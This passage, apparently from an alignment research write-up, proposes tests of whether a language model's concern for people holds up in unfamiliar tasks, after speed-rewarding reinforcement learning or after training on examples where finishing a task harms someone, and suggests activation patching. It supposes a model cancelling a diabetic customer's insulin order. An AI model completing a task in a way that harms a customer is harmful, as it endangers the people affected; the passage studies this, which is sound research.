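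The tests should involve situations unlike any in the training conversations, such as the pharmacy list, where nobody pleads and helping would interfere with the model's task. Researchers should then repeat the tests after unrelated training, after reinforcement learning that rewards speed, and after adding a small share of examples in which finishing the task harms someone. Patching could show whether the same features produce the model's concern for the diabetic customer and its comfort for a bereaved one. A small network might cancel the insulin order only because it doesn't know what happens to a diabetic without insulin, so researchers should ask it what happens before they call it uncaring.
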